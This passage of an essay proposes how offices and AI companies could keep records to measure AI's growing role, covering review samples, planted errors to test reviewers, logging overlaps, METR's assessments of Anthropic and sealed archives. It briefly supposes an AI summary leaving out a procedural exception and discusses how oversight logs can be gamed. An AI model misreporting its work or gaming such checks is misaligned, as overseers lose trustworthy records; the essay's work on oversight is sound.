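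A sample of 790 is too small for some questions. If the true rate of disagreement were 0.2 per cent, the sample would have a 21 per cent chance of containing none (0.998⁷⁹⁰). A group that makes up a tenth of applicants would supply about 79 cases, and the margin of error at a 9 per cent rate would grow to more than six percentage points. An office worried about one group would have to sample more applicants from that group.

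The sample can't show how well officials check drafts in their routine work. To measure that, the office could plant known errors among the ordinary drafts, as Anthropic's researchers did, and stop each one before it reached an applicant. If officials caught 90 of 100, the detection rate would be 90 per cent, give or take about six points. The officials should know that such tests take place, but not which drafts are tests.

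Human-only samples become harder to collect once people are used to AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this problem in February. It was paying software developers to do tasks they had submitted, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

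METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It concluded that the missing tasks made its estimate of AI's benefit unreliable and probably too low. A benefits office can avoid part of this problem by drawing the sample of cases itself and making work on them a normal part of the job. But it can't restore skills its staff have already lost, which is a reason to begin early.

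### Overlaps and interviews

When an office replaces its logging software, it should run the old and new versions together for a while. Suppose the old log counts the time from opening a file to signing it, and the new one counts only the time the file is on the screen. In a month when both run, the medians are 18 and 12 minutes. If the new log shows a median of 10 minutes three years later, the fall should be measured from 12, not 18. US statisticians did the same kind of comparison when they coded one year's deaths under two sets of rules.

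Companies that measure AI use already face such breaks. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI model Claude, Anthropic (2026) documented several changes, including a higher sampling rate and a new classifier to label what each conversation produced. Later readers can use a list like this to see where to expect a jump, but they need an overlap between the old and new methods to measure its size.

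Permission requests are another example. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent approval. The later figure of 97 per cent is a rise only if both cover the same kinds of request. Neither covers actions that the agent took without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40 per cent.

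On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Approval logs from before and after that date record different sets of actions, so a researcher who doesn't know the date might conclude that users had suddenly changed their behaviour.

An office that changes its AI model needs an overlap too. Running both models on the same sample would show whether a drop in overrides came from the new drafts or from the reviewers. The supplier may withdraw the old model, so the office would have to do this before the switch.

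Recorded interviews could preserve knowledge that is never logged, such as which applications make an experienced official suspicious or what happens to someone who overrules the system too often. The office should interview the caseworkers themselves, whose views are largely missing from the records of the German pension insurers.

Fisheries researchers have learned to ask about particular occasions, and the same approach suits interviews with officials. "When did you last reject a draft, and what happened next?" should produce a more reliable answer than "How much do you rely on the AI?" Interviewers could also ask officials to talk through a file as they decide it, and repeat the questions every few years.

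General staff surveys are easier to run but can be weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, objected that a survey of how staff used a model revealed little about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### What AI companies measure

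AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures, covering AI-led research, oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

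This comes closer to measuring authority than a count of staff or of AI-written text. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern behind it as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A model could misjudge who led a project, especially if people settled the direction in an unrecorded conversation. If a newer model does the rating next year, part of any change in the estimate may come from the switch of models. To make estimates comparable over time, Anthropic would need to keep the rated material, the instructions and the model version, and have people rate a sample as well.

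The percentage also depends on how much work there is. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected in a comment that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose people still lead 100 projects, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude's share is 26 per cent (35 ÷ 135), although people have given up no projects. Publishing the number of projects beside the percentage would help show whether Claude had taken over people's projects or added new ones.

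Outside evaluators can check some of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The study used performance data, computing and staffing records, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

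According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't retrace most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing.

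The missing evidence matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't judge that disagreement now, but someone could in 2040 if the full evidence survived. There is therefore a good case for sealing such material instead of letting the company decide alone how long to keep it.

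### Five objections

Storage would cost the benefits office very little. If each AI draft and its final letter together take up 50 kilobytes, a year's worth comes to about 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Procedures and delegations take up far less. Staff time would cost more, especially for the human-only sample.

In 2026 the 237 hours for the sample would be less than 1 per cent of the time officials spend on review. By 2030 they would be more than a third, because ordinary review would have shrunk to about 670 hours a year. Managers would therefore be most tempted to drop the sample when the AI had taken over the most work. A budget fixed at the start would make that harder.

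Staff may reasonably see the recording of review times as surveillance. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to categorise what is on a researcher's screen, and acknowledge that it raises privacy concerns. A benefits office doesn't need anything so intrusive, because its case system can record when somebody opened and signed a file. Replacing names with codes, storing the records with an outside custodian and keeping them closed for a set period would further reduce the risk to privacy. The office could also ban the use of these data in appraisals.

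Anyone who knows what the log measures can also game it. Besides leaving files open, officials might make pointless edits to meet a target for overrides. Managers also have reasons to make review look thorough. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies, fearing government intervention, could understate how much they have automated. They suggest that independent organisations check the figures.

Keeping the texts partly protects against gaming, because a later reader can tell changes to the outcome from changes to punctuation. Results from planted errors are even harder to fake, as long as nobody can recognise which errors were planted. Neither measure would stop an office from quietly deleting the records of a bad month, which is a reason to send copies elsewhere as the records are made.

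Many offices already use AI, so a baseline from 2026 won't describe a world without it. It can still serve as a starting point for measuring later change, provided its makers label it honestly. Where old case files survive, an office could also have a current AI system decide applications that people decided in, say, 2019, under that year's rules. Comparing the two sets of decisions would extend the record back to before the AI arrived. But the old files may hold only results, and the people who could explain them may soon retire.

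The last objection is that AI may write the records. An official could ask a chatbot for "reasons" in a case meant to be decided only by humans, or an AI could summarise the old procedures and leave out an exception. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems also produce extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's.

Timestamps and version numbers that ordinary software records automatically are safer evidence than a model's account of its own reasoning. For the human-only sample, the office could have officials work on computers without access to AI and ask them to dictate their reasons. Payroll records and organisation charts provide a further check because other departments create them for other purposes.

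### Who could hold the records?

The office is a poor sole custodian of its own records, since its staff may find the contents embarrassing or throw them out when the office moves. A national archive is the natural choice for a public body, because it has experience with closed collections and will probably outlast any software supplier. But it usually receives records years after their creation, too late for logs that an office may delete after six months.

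A national statistics office could take copies sooner and is used to giving researchers supervised access to confidential data. Private employers might prefer a university data archive under a research agreement. Regulators have the power to demand records, but staff and companies may be less candid if the custodian can also punish them.

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies report confidentially to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Both would let outsiders see more of the evidence now. But an evaluator who reads a file on the company's computers may not have a copy, and a report to a government may contain only the final figures.

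A sealed deposit would go further than either proposal. The company would give an archive the unredacted evidence behind each published figure, to be opened on an agreed date, when the commercial secrets in it should have lost most of their value. Keeping copies in archives in two countries would make it harder for a single government or budget cut to destroy everything. It would also give thieves two places to attack, so the most personal records might be better kept in only one.

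The depositor could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The fingerprints would let people in 2040 confirm they had the same evidence evaluators saw in 2026, without revealing any of it in the meantime. They would not show that the evidence was accurate when the company deposited it.
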